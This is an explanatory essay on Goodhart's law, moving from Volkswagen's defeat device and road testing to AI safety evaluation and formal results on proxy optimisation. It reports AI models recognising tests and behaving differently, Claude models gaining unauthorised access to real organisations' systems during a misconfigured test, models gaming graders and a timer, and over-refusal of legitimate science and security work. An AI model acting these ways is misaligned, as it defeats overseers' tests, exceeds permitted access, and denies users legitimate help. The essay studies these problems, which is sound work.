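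This comparison gave regulators a reason to investigate, but it did not prove fraud, because a car can pass in the laboratory and pollute on the road without software that recognises a test. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars, but the recall did little to reduce emissions. In September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed such software.

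The EPA issued a notice of violation to Volkswagen on 18 September. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars detected when they were being tested for emissions and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. Such software is known in American law as a "defeat device" and is prohibited. Of the four mechanisms, this is an adversarial failure, because the company deliberately manipulated the measure.

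The first notice covered roughly 482,000 cars sold in the United States since 2008, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*. A second notice added models with larger engines. Volkswagen admitted installing the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide and has paid over €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to the Norwegian news report *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* in Teknisk Ukeblad.

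The EPA told owners that the cars presented no safety hazard and remained legal to drive. The harm was spread thinly over everyone who breathed the air, so researchers had to estimate it with models. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Harvard first multiplied each car's excess emissions per kilometre by the distance the affected cars had travelled. It then used an atmospheric model to estimate how much these emissions increased people's exposure to fine particles and ozone, and applied known relationships between exposure and death rates. The team estimated that the excess emissions caused about 59 early deaths in the United States between 2008 and 2015, or about one for every 8,000 cars. The uncertainty range was 10 to 150 deaths, partly because road emissions varied so much and partly because the health effects of small exposures are uncertain.

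### Cars that passed without recognising the test

Other makers' diesels also polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. ICCT (2014) combined portable measurements from 15 modern diesel cars over 97 trips, totalling more than 140 hours and 6,400 km. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the limit in Euro 6, the European standard then coming into force. A few did much better than the rest, so the technology for cleaner driving already existed. The sample was not random. Outside organisations supplied the European data, and all but one belonged to the working group that was designing Europe's future road test.

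Britain's Department for Transport found a similar gap when it tested popular diesels after the Volkswagen scandal. Cars built to the older Euro 5 standard, which allowed 180 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, emitted an average of 1,135 on the road. Euro 6 cars, with a limit of 80, emitted an average of 500. Both groups emitted about six times their limits on average. However, the department found no sign that makers outside the Volkswagen group had used the same kind of software.

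Those figures also suggest that the laboratory limit had some effect on road emissions. The limit fell by 56% between the two standards, and average road emissions in the British sample fell by about the same percentage. The comparison is rough because the two groups contained different models, and over a longer period European road emissions fell much less than the limits did. A newer car could be cleaner on the road than an older one and still emit far more there than the laboratory limit.

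A carmaker can produce such a gap between test and road emissions by tuning the engine to the test. The carmaker knows the test's temperature, speeds and accelerations, so it can make the emission controls work well under those conditions and accept higher emissions under others. For instance, many diesels send some exhaust back into the engine to reduce NOx, but recirculate less in cold weather. Makers argue that this protects the engine from deposits. The software responds to temperature both in the test and on the road, so it does not need to detect whether a test is under way.

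Suppose a car emits 70 milligrams per kilometre when its controls work fully and 500 when they don't. The controls work fully throughout the laboratory test, but during only 30% of ordinary driving. The car's average on the road is then

0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 500 = 371 milligrams per kilometre

The 371 is more than five times the laboratory result of 70. Repeating the laboratory test a hundred times would estimate the 70 more precisely but would not measure the 371. If the software recognised the test and otherwise always reduced the emissions controls, the average would be 500. The maker's intention matters greatly in deciding guilt, but it does not change how much pollution people breathe.

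Passing a test is therefore evidence of safety only to the extent that behaviour during the test predicts behaviour outside it, and the same applies to AI models that can recognise tests. If every car emitted twice as much on the road as in the laboratory, a regulator could halve the limit. But no such adjustment works when two cars pass the same test and one emits its laboratory amount on the road while the other emits 35 times the limit.

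Because legal tuning was so widespread, it may have done more harm than Volkswagen's fraud. Another group of researchers estimated that NOx emitted above the limits by diesel vehicles in 11 large markets caused about 38,000 early deaths worldwide in 2015. This figure includes Volkswagen's cars as well as lorries and buses, which contributed more than cars overall. The figure can't be compared directly with the 59 American deaths, and some of the other excess emissions may also have been illegal.

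### What courts count as cheating

Courts have disagreed about when tuning becomes an illegal defeat device. In 2022 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that Volkswagen software was a defeat device because it kept NOx within the limit only between 15°C and 33°C, and Europeans often drive in colder weather. Under this ruling, a carmaker can break the law without programming a car to recognise a test.

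London's High Court took a narrower view in July 2026, in a case brought by about 1.6 million claimants. According to the official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and be intended to make the emissions controls work better when it senses the test than in other driving. Showing that the controls work less well on the road is not enough. Both sides had agreed that the law did not require the cars to meet the laboratory limits outside the laboratory.

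The judge examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants, reports that she found prohibited devices in one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroën models. She was not persuaded that the Mercedes device affected emissions.

Under a broader definition of a prohibited device, the judge would have found such devices in cars from every lead manufacturer, but most of the allegations would still have failed. Some would have failed because the device operated only outside normal driving conditions, which she defined as those that drivers meet commonly and regularly. Others would have failed because the claimants had not proved that the emission controls became less effective. Examining software on paper was usually not enough without test data, and no method of isolating one setting's effect on NOx was entirely satisfactory.

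The claimants' lawyers said the court had interpreted the law much more narrowly than courts elsewhere in Europe, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). Manufacturers replied that their cars were fundamentally different from Volkswagen's and that emission controls may legitimately work differently under some conditions. Neither reading of the law establishes how much each car polluted, so a judge can correctly find that a car complied even though it emitted several times the laboratory limit on the road.

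In October the judge in the British case refused the claimants permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). They have to ask the Court of Appeal directly, which their lawyers intend to do. In August another judge had refused to delay a trial over compensation from Mercedes, according to New Law Journal's *Mercedes ‘Dieselgate’ trial given green light* (2026). Mercedes argues that its customers lost nothing, as Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports.

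In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud after a trial of almost four years, and sentenced two of them to prison (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*). The convictions are under appeal. According to idowa's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* (2026), the last major trial opened on 24 November 2026 and concerns more than nine million vehicles. Prosecutors accuse the defendants of knowing about the illegal software and failing to stop production and sales. The court has scheduled hearings until December 2028.

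### Testing cars on the road

Europe's main fix was to add a road test to the laboratory test. From September 2017, new models had to pass the road test while carrying portable instruments like those the West Virginia researchers had used. A tester drives the car on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, split roughly equally between town, country and motorway. Traffic, hills and weather vary, so a carmaker can no longer tune a car to one known pattern of speeds.

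Road results are also less repeatable, and portable instruments are less precise than laboratory ones, so the rules allow a car to exceed the laboratory limit on the road by a set factor. The table shows how this worked for diesel cars with a limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre. Each step applied first to new models, then to all new cars. The gap was two years for the first step and about a year for later ones.

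| New models from | Multiple of the laboratory limit | NOx allowed on the road (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.5, later 1.43 | 120, later 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

The first factor was much larger than measurement error could justify, because it was also meant to give makers time to redesign their cars. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged it, and in 2018 a European court agreed that the Commission had no power to relax the limit in this way. A higher court overturned that decision in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case. Even the relaxed limit of 168 mg/km was well below the average of 500 mg/km that Britain had measured.

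Diesels approved under the road test have generally emitted much less NOx than earlier Euro 6 cars, and many have stayed below 80 milligrams per kilometre on the road. The new test was probably a major reason, since carmakers now needed emission controls that worked in ordinary driving. But Europe also introduced a more demanding laboratory cycle at the same time, and the scandal had brought lawsuits, bad publicity and threats by cities to ban older diesels.

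The road test still has limits that a carmaker can learn. It excludes very cold and very hot weather, high mountains and the most aggressive driving. Because the trip lasts at least 90 minutes, the first few minutes after a cold start, when a catalyst works poorly, have little effect on the result. Many real journeys in towns last only a few minutes. A car that is clean when new may also pollute more as its parts age or if an owner disables the emission controls. Cars sold before the change stay on the road for years.

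Since September 2020, EU rules have required national authorities to check cars already on the market. The rules also allow the European Commission to test these cars and fine makers up to €30,000 per car. Such checks can catch faults that appear after approval, and they are harder to prepare for if the authority chooses the cars and varies the test conditions without telling the maker.

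## Compliance: refusals and test results as evidence of a safe AI model

Developers rely on tests to judge whether an AI model is safe before millions of people use it. An early and still common test for chatbots is whether the model refuses harmful requests. Testers send it prompts that ask for help with fraud, weapons or other crimes, and a grader sorts the replies into full refusals, partial refusals and answers. The refusal rate is the share of these prompts that the model refuses.

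A high refusal rate on harmful prompts seemed a good sign because the most obvious danger of a chatbot was that it might tell people how to do harm, such as how to poison someone. Refusals are also easy to recognise, whereas it takes an expert to judge whether an answer would help a poisoner. But a model can make two errors, answering harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, and the rate measures only the first. Suppose four models each receive 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous.

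| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 200 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| Answers everything | 0 (0%) | 250 (100%) |
| Refuses if a prompt contains alarming words | 190 (95%) | 150 (60%) |
| Considers what the prompt means | 190 (95%) | 245 (98%) |

The model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful prompts but is useless. The last two models have the same refusal rate, but one of them refuses harmless requests from 100 people, an error researchers call over-refusal.

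Even a low rate of over-refusal can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. If 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, a model that refuses 99% of those and 2% of the rest will refuse 990 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones. About 95% of its refusals will be of harmless requests. That may still be worthwhile if the 990 harmful requests could have led to deaths, but the refusal rate on harmful prompts doesn't help decide whether it is.

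### Measuring over-refusal

One of the first benchmarks for over-refusal was *XSTest* (2023), which has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. One configuration of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%. A model from Mistral fully refused only two prompts and partly refused another two. With a system prompt that told it to be careful, the same model fully refused 9.6% and partly refused 9.2%, which raised its total from 1.6% to 18.8%. A developer who tested only harmful prompts would not have noticed the increase.

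*OR-Bench* (2024) expanded the measurement to 80,000 prompts, including 1,000 especially difficult ones, and compared 32 models. It also includes 600 toxic prompts, so a model cannot do well on the whole benchmark by answering everything. The paper concludes that refusal is "a false binary", because a model can often respond usefully while leaving out the harmful part of an answer.

These benchmarks become outdated quickly. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest may have become less challenging for the best models. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) added more types of prompt and conversations in which a model has to use the user's earlier messages to see that a request is harmless.

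A current model can understand a harmless question and still refuse it because its developer has restricted the whole subject. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the 2026 announcement of that model, reports the model's scores on three tests of biology, genetics and medicinal chemistry, but gives none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because they refused most of the questions. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, and some of the questions may have had dangerous uses, so this is not a clean measurement of over-refusal. But a model that refuses most of a science test is much less useful to anyone doing that kind of science.

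Anthropic accepts this drawback deliberately. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's strict biological safeguards in a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that the safeguards were commercially costly, that trials of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology had produced concerning results, and that Anthropic had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. XSTest would not detect a policy like this one, since a model could answer every question about killing a computer program and still refuse to discuss a biological virus.

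### Judging the answer instead of the request

If a model can only answer in full or refuse, its response depends on a guess about the user's purpose. A question about picking locks may come from a locksmith or a burglar, and a wrong guess means either helping the burglar or refusing the locksmith. In August 2025, with GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a training approach called "safe completions", in which the reward depended on how safe the answer was, regardless of how the request looked.

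The reward multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for safety. Suppose both run from 0 to 1 and someone asks about a weakness in a common type of lock. A complete guide to opening it might score 1 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, giving a reward of 0.2. A bare refusal would score 1 for safety but perhaps 0.1 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains why the lock is weak and which one to buy instead would help a locksmith without helping a burglar much, so it might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, giving a reward of 0.63. Training would then favour this third answer.

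OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave safer answers than o3 to questions with both harmless and harmful uses. GPT-5 was also more helpful, and its unsafe answers tended to be less dangerous. The company was testing its own method. If these results are right, a model can become safer while refusing less often, and someone who tracked only refusals would have concluded that it had become less safe. Judging the safety of answers is closer to the goal than counting refusals, but it is harder because the grader has to estimate how much harm an answer could do.

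### Security work that GPT-6 Astra refuses

Judging the answer works less well when an attacker and a defender need the same answer. In computer security, one example is a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates a weakness by using it. A defender writes one to confirm that a reported weakness is real and to check that a repair has worked, but an attacker may be able to use the same program to break in.

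At launch, GPT-6 Astra would review code for weaknesses and repair them, but it refused to write proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI explained that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known weaknesses into working attacks. Without its safeguards, Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a version of the test built from recent weaknesses, Astra also found and used two previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers.

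The refusals have a serious purpose, but much of the burden falls on defenders. OpenAI acknowledges that its extra safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. A defender who can't confirm a weakness with Astra has to do it by hand or use a less capable model, and the weakness may stay unfixed in the meantime. The refusal rate can't establish whether the policy makes software safer overall, because it doesn't measure how many attacks the policy prevents or how much defensive work it delays.

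OpenAI planned to loosen the limits within weeks through its Daybreak programme, which would allow more defensive work, such as checking weaknesses and analysing malicious software. Anthropic offers approved organisations Mythos, a version of its Fable model with fewer safeguards. Both companies are using information about the customer to distinguish defensive use from misuse, because the request and the answer are not enough to tell them apart.

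### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Developers also report scores on benchmarks for honesty, ethics and bias. These scores can rise simply because a model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this was the likely explanation.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the scores on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so a single number could summarise most of the difference in capability. They then ranked the models by this number and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that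 they are unrelated and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | Avoiding social bias | 77% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social bias | −37% |
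| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful acts in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the benchmarks in the first four rows are at least as closely related to general capability as ordinary capability tests are. ETHICS mostly tests whether a model knows what people consider right, and more capable models know more. The last two rows cover what a model does, and there the more capable models tended to behave worse.

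Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a company presents an improvement in capability as progress in safety. Companies can do this without bad faith. BBQ includes its clear questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, yet Google DeepMind reported results on the clear questions as a measure of safety.

The choice of formula can have the same effect. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a forecaster's confidence matches the results, is in its simplest form the average of

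(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time. Both judge their own reliability perfectly, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Lower is better, so the second model looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy across chat models. For a different formula, which isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy, the correlation was only 20.1%.

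Some aspects of safety improve with capability, which limits how much these correlations can prove. A model that misreads fewer instructions will delete fewer files by accident, which benefits the files' owner whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, but add that such systems could do more harm if misused. A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can therefore still be useful, but a higher score on it is poor evidence that the developer has done anything for safety beyond building a better model. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, because a benchmark that measures nothing useful could also be unrelated to capability.

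On OpenAI's internal test of safety when operating a computer, Astra's failure rate was 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement could come from Astra's far greater capability or from OpenAI's heavy investment in training it to respect users' intentions, and it is hard to separate the two.

The models Ren and colleagues analysed date from 2024 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for current ones. There is some reason to doubt that it holds for sycophancy, because Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend among models released after 2024. However, they used a different measure of sycophancy and did not compare it with capability.

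### Models that can recognise a test

A language model has much more information than Volkswagen's cars had for working out whether it is being tested, and it may behave differently if it concludes that it is. If a scenario looks invented, the model may treat it as an exercise and respond as exercises usually require, without trying to deceive anyone.

The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose a model would do something seriously harmful in 1% of difficult situations but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, and the tests are independent, its chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a failure is

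(1 − 0.01 × (1 − *r*))¹⁰⁰⁰

| Share of tests recognised | Chance of no failures in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% |

Suppose a model causes serious harm in 1% of cases but behaves safely whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises none of 1,000 tests, a clean record all but rules out that rate of harm. The record is still strong evidence if the model recognises half the tests. If it recognises 99%, it would have a clean record about nine times in ten, so the record would barely distinguish it from a safe model. Running 10,000 tests would reduce that chance to 37%, but if the model recognised every test, running more would not help. A developer therefore needs to estimate the share of tests the model recognises before it can interpret a good result, and this share is hard to measure because a model may recognise a test without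 mentioning it.

In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that the model's ability to recognise tests might weaken the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which examines whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

A model can also be wrong about being in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The tests' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the system connected to the open internet. Behaviour that would have been acceptable in a simulation therefore affected real organisations. People disagree about how much the incidents reveal about the models. According to a critic's account in Mowshowitz's article, Anthropic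 told Congress in a letter that such incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from that letter.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most thorough recent attempt to draw a conclusion about safety from this kind of evidence. Part of it assesses whether misalignment, meaning that a model has aims or tendencies its developers do not want, could lead to catastrophe in high-stakes settings. Anthropic rated this risk as low, up from very low in February.

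Test results are only part of Anthropic's safety argument. It thinks its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and expects little harm from the forms of misalignment it already knows about. It also argues that it would very probably have noticed severe misalignment that affected a model's behaviour everywhere, citing its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models and its alignment assessment. It argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if these judgements were wrong. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

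In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

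METR and Anthropic agree on the rating, but how long it will last depends on the reason for it. If a model is safe because it can't yet cause a catastrophe, that reason will stop applying as models improve. Good evidence about how a model is inclined to behave might still be useful when the next model is more capable. Improvements in capability raise scores on many of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied, but they would also weaken METR's main reason for thinking the risk is low.

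Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process. METR expects the terms of future reviews to differ.

There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. AI companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Højmark and colleagues found the same difficulty in coding tasks, where a model that had learned to satisfy its grader looked just like one that was trying to do the job properly.

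### Evidence closer to actual harm

Researchers can evaluate refusals more directly by measuring what people can do with a model's help. In the kind of biology trial that Amodei mentioned, they can randomly give some participants access to a model and compare how well the two groups complete a task. If the groups do equally well, answering the questions probably added little danger, even if the answers looked alarming. If the group with the model does much better, refusing such questions could prevent harm. Developers could similarly test how much refusals hinder legitimate work by giving security engineers or biologists versions of a model with and without its restrictions and comparing how much they complete.

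For alignment tests, the nearest equivalent of putting instruments on a car is to examine what models do in actual work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three of the four incidents. It missed the fourth because the search overlooked a set of transcripts of tests with internet access. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and other evaluations. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them, selected by an initial scan, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A search on that scale is much better evidence than a few hundred staged scenarios. But most of the transcripts came from training and testing rather than customers' use, and the result depends on how reliably Claude recognises misconduct by Claude. Anthropic could estimate that reliability by adding known cases to the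 transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) called for better tracking of incidents, further tests and filtering of training data. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) rated real incidents on two scales: how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user had allowed, and how deceptive it was. These scales give a serious incident more weight than a trivial one, which a simple pass rate does not. METR also considered it more promising to assess a whole company at regular intervals than to judge each model once at its release. Companies use their most powerful models internally before releasing them, so a test at release can come after some of the risk has been taken.

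## When more optimisation of a proxy harms the goal: the formal results

Some proxies still serve the goal when heavily optimised, as the four-hour limit did when it saved lives despite gaming, but others harm the goal once they are optimised far enough. Several groups of researchers have tried to prove what makes the difference. Each proof depends on assumptions about the proxy's errors, the resources available or the options an optimiser can reach, and these assumptions may not hold for a real proxy.

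### Rare large errors

In the earlier example of choosing among 1,000 candidates, selection helped because the goal values and the errors were both normally distributed, so very large errors almost never occurred. Now suppose one candidate in 1,000 also has a grading fault that adds 100 points to its score, whatever its goal value.

If no candidate has the fault, selection works as before. If exactly one has it, that candidate wins, with an expected goal value of 0, the same as a random choice. A pool of 100 has no faulty candidates about 90% of the time, so the winner's expected goal value is about 0.90 × 1.77 = 1.6. For a pool of 1,000, the chance of having no faulty candidates is only 37%, which gives 0.37 × 2.29, or 0.84. When a pool of this size has several faulty candidates, the best of them tends to win, which adds about 0.12 and brings the total to about 1.0.

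| Candidates | Chance that at least one is faulty | Winner's goal value | Winner's goal value if there were no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 2.3 | 3.4 |

Searching 1,000 candidates instead of 100 makes the result worse. The result improves again in the last row only because every fault is worth the same 100 points. A pool of a million has about 1,000 faulty candidates, and selecting by score again favours the better ones among them. If a few faults were worth 1,000 points and fewer still 10,000, the larger search would find those instead.

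Errors like these, which do not become negligibly rare at any size, have a heavy tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential decay as the value grows. Financial returns are a standard example, whereas the normal distribution is light-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved one result for light-tailed error and one for heavy-tailed error, both assuming that the error is independent of the goal. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value of candidates with proxy scores above a cut-off grows without limit as the cut-off rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected goal value eventually falls back to that of a random choice.

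If the goal value and the error are independent standard normals, a score of 4 could come from a goal value of 2 and an error of 2, or from a goal value of 0 and an error of 4. The even split is about 55 times as likely, so a high score is good evidence of a high goal value. With a heavy-tailed error, a huge score nearly always comes from one huge error, so it gives almost no information about the goal value.

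In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied cases between these extremes. In several of their examples the goal value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a random choice yields 0.5 on average. If the errors follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1, the expected goal value rises to 0.9 and stays there however strict the selection. With an average error of 1, it levels off at 0.58. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless but harmless.

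In the strong form, further optimisation harms the goal. Suppose that errors above any given size are eight times as common as errors above twice that size, and that the smallest error is at most 0.1. The average goal value then falls from 0.92 among candidates who score above 1.1 to 0.67 among those above 2 and 0.53 among those above 10. The score can become negatively correlated with the goal among the top candidates. This happens because a candidate with a low goal value needs a larger error to pass the cut-off, and under this kind of distribution, candidates who need larger errors tend to pass it by a wider margin.

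El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the score remains an excellent guide to the goal when the goal and the error both have heavy tails of this type and the goal's tail is heavier. This is because the most extreme scores then come mostly from extreme goal values.

### Errors that depend on the goal

Real errors often violate the independence assumption. For example, bad answers may contain the features that fool a grader. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which only middling candidates, those with goal values between −1 and 1, have any error. The errors are normally distributed and average zero at every goal value, but the highest scores still go almost entirely to middling candidates, so the winner's expected goal value can't rise above 1 however large the pool.

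El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which selecting more strongly on the proxy eventually drives the expected goal value down without limit. In their case, the proxy's error averages zero and has the same spread at every goal value, but its tail is heaviest where the goal value is lowest.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation program whose users come to like whatever they have been shown. The proxy predicted users' satisfaction correctly except that it underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the correlation between the proxy and the goal was 0.8. The best version had a goal value of 56,539, but the version with the highest proxy score had one of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real feeds, but it is a good reason not to rely on a correlation measured before optimisation.

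Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent in two settings. When both are normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising even if the two are related. The correlation among the top candidates still falls towards zero, as it did in the earlier example, but Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign because selection continues to help. In the other setting, candidates with low goal values tend to have large, heavy-tailed errors, and optimisation pushes the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster there when the error's tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail is not enough to predict the damage.

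Tails may not matter when there are only a few possible answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare trick | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy has a correlation of about 0.88 with quality because the trick is rare. A random answer has an average quality of 0.74. The highest-scoring of four answers averages 0.84, but the highest-scoring of 100 averages 0.47, because a set of 100 usually includes one that uses the trick. The errors are small, and the harm arises because the worst answer has the highest score.

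### Whether real proxies have heavy tails

When a model is trained on a reward model, the usual penalty for moving away from the original model depends on KL divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of giving an answer and the original model's, averaged over the trained model's answers.

Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can't be relied on when the reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose that once in a billion attempts, the original model gives a flawed answer with a reward of 10,000. A new model that gives this answer once in 1,000 attempts gains 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.013, compared with 0.19 for always picking the better of two answers. The penalty is tiny because 99.9% of the new model's answers are the same as before, which also means that almost none of them are better.

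The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. No such model exists if the reward has an upper limit. The optimisation method also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for one class of heavy-tailed rewards, taking the best of *n* answers can raise the expected reward only slowly as *n* grows, which avoids the most severe failure.

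Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot with one of them. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though one was ambiguous. They then searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A language model that produced the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward, at a greater KL divergence than choosing the best of a million answers. This is encouraging, but the search covered a minute fraction of possible text, and the reward models were small.

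Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, they argue that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or predict the point where optimisation becomes harmful. They think the error can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They therefore consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default and call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

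Their point about locating the breaking point is hard to dispute, but they argue for the rest without proving it. A tail that can't be measured isn't necessarily heavy. Developers can also learn something by checking high-scoring outputs with a slower and better measure, as METR did when it asked maintainers to review patches that had passed the tests. Such checks can reveal a failure after some optimisation, but they can't guarantee that the next round will be safe.

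The heavy-tail results best fit the graphics task in which o3 interfered with the timer, because when a program appears almost infinitely fast, the error in its measured speed has practically no upper limit.

### Features that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can measure part of the goal perfectly and still do harm because of what it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several features that people value and limited resources, so that more of one feature eventually means less of another. The proxy depends on only some of these features, and an optimiser changes the world step by step until the proxy reaches its maximum.

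Their example is a social media feed with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, the diversity of posts and the community's well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The company measures only revenue and engagement quality, and the feed starts with little of either.

| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
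|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partly optimised | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The total rises at first because the feed had too little of the measured features. After the middle row, each further gain in those features is smaller than the loss it causes in the others. Raising revenue from 5 to 6 uses 11 units of the limit (36 − 25), while lowering diversity from 5 to 4 frees only 9 (25 − 16). The proxy goes up throughout, so the company would see no sign of the turning point.

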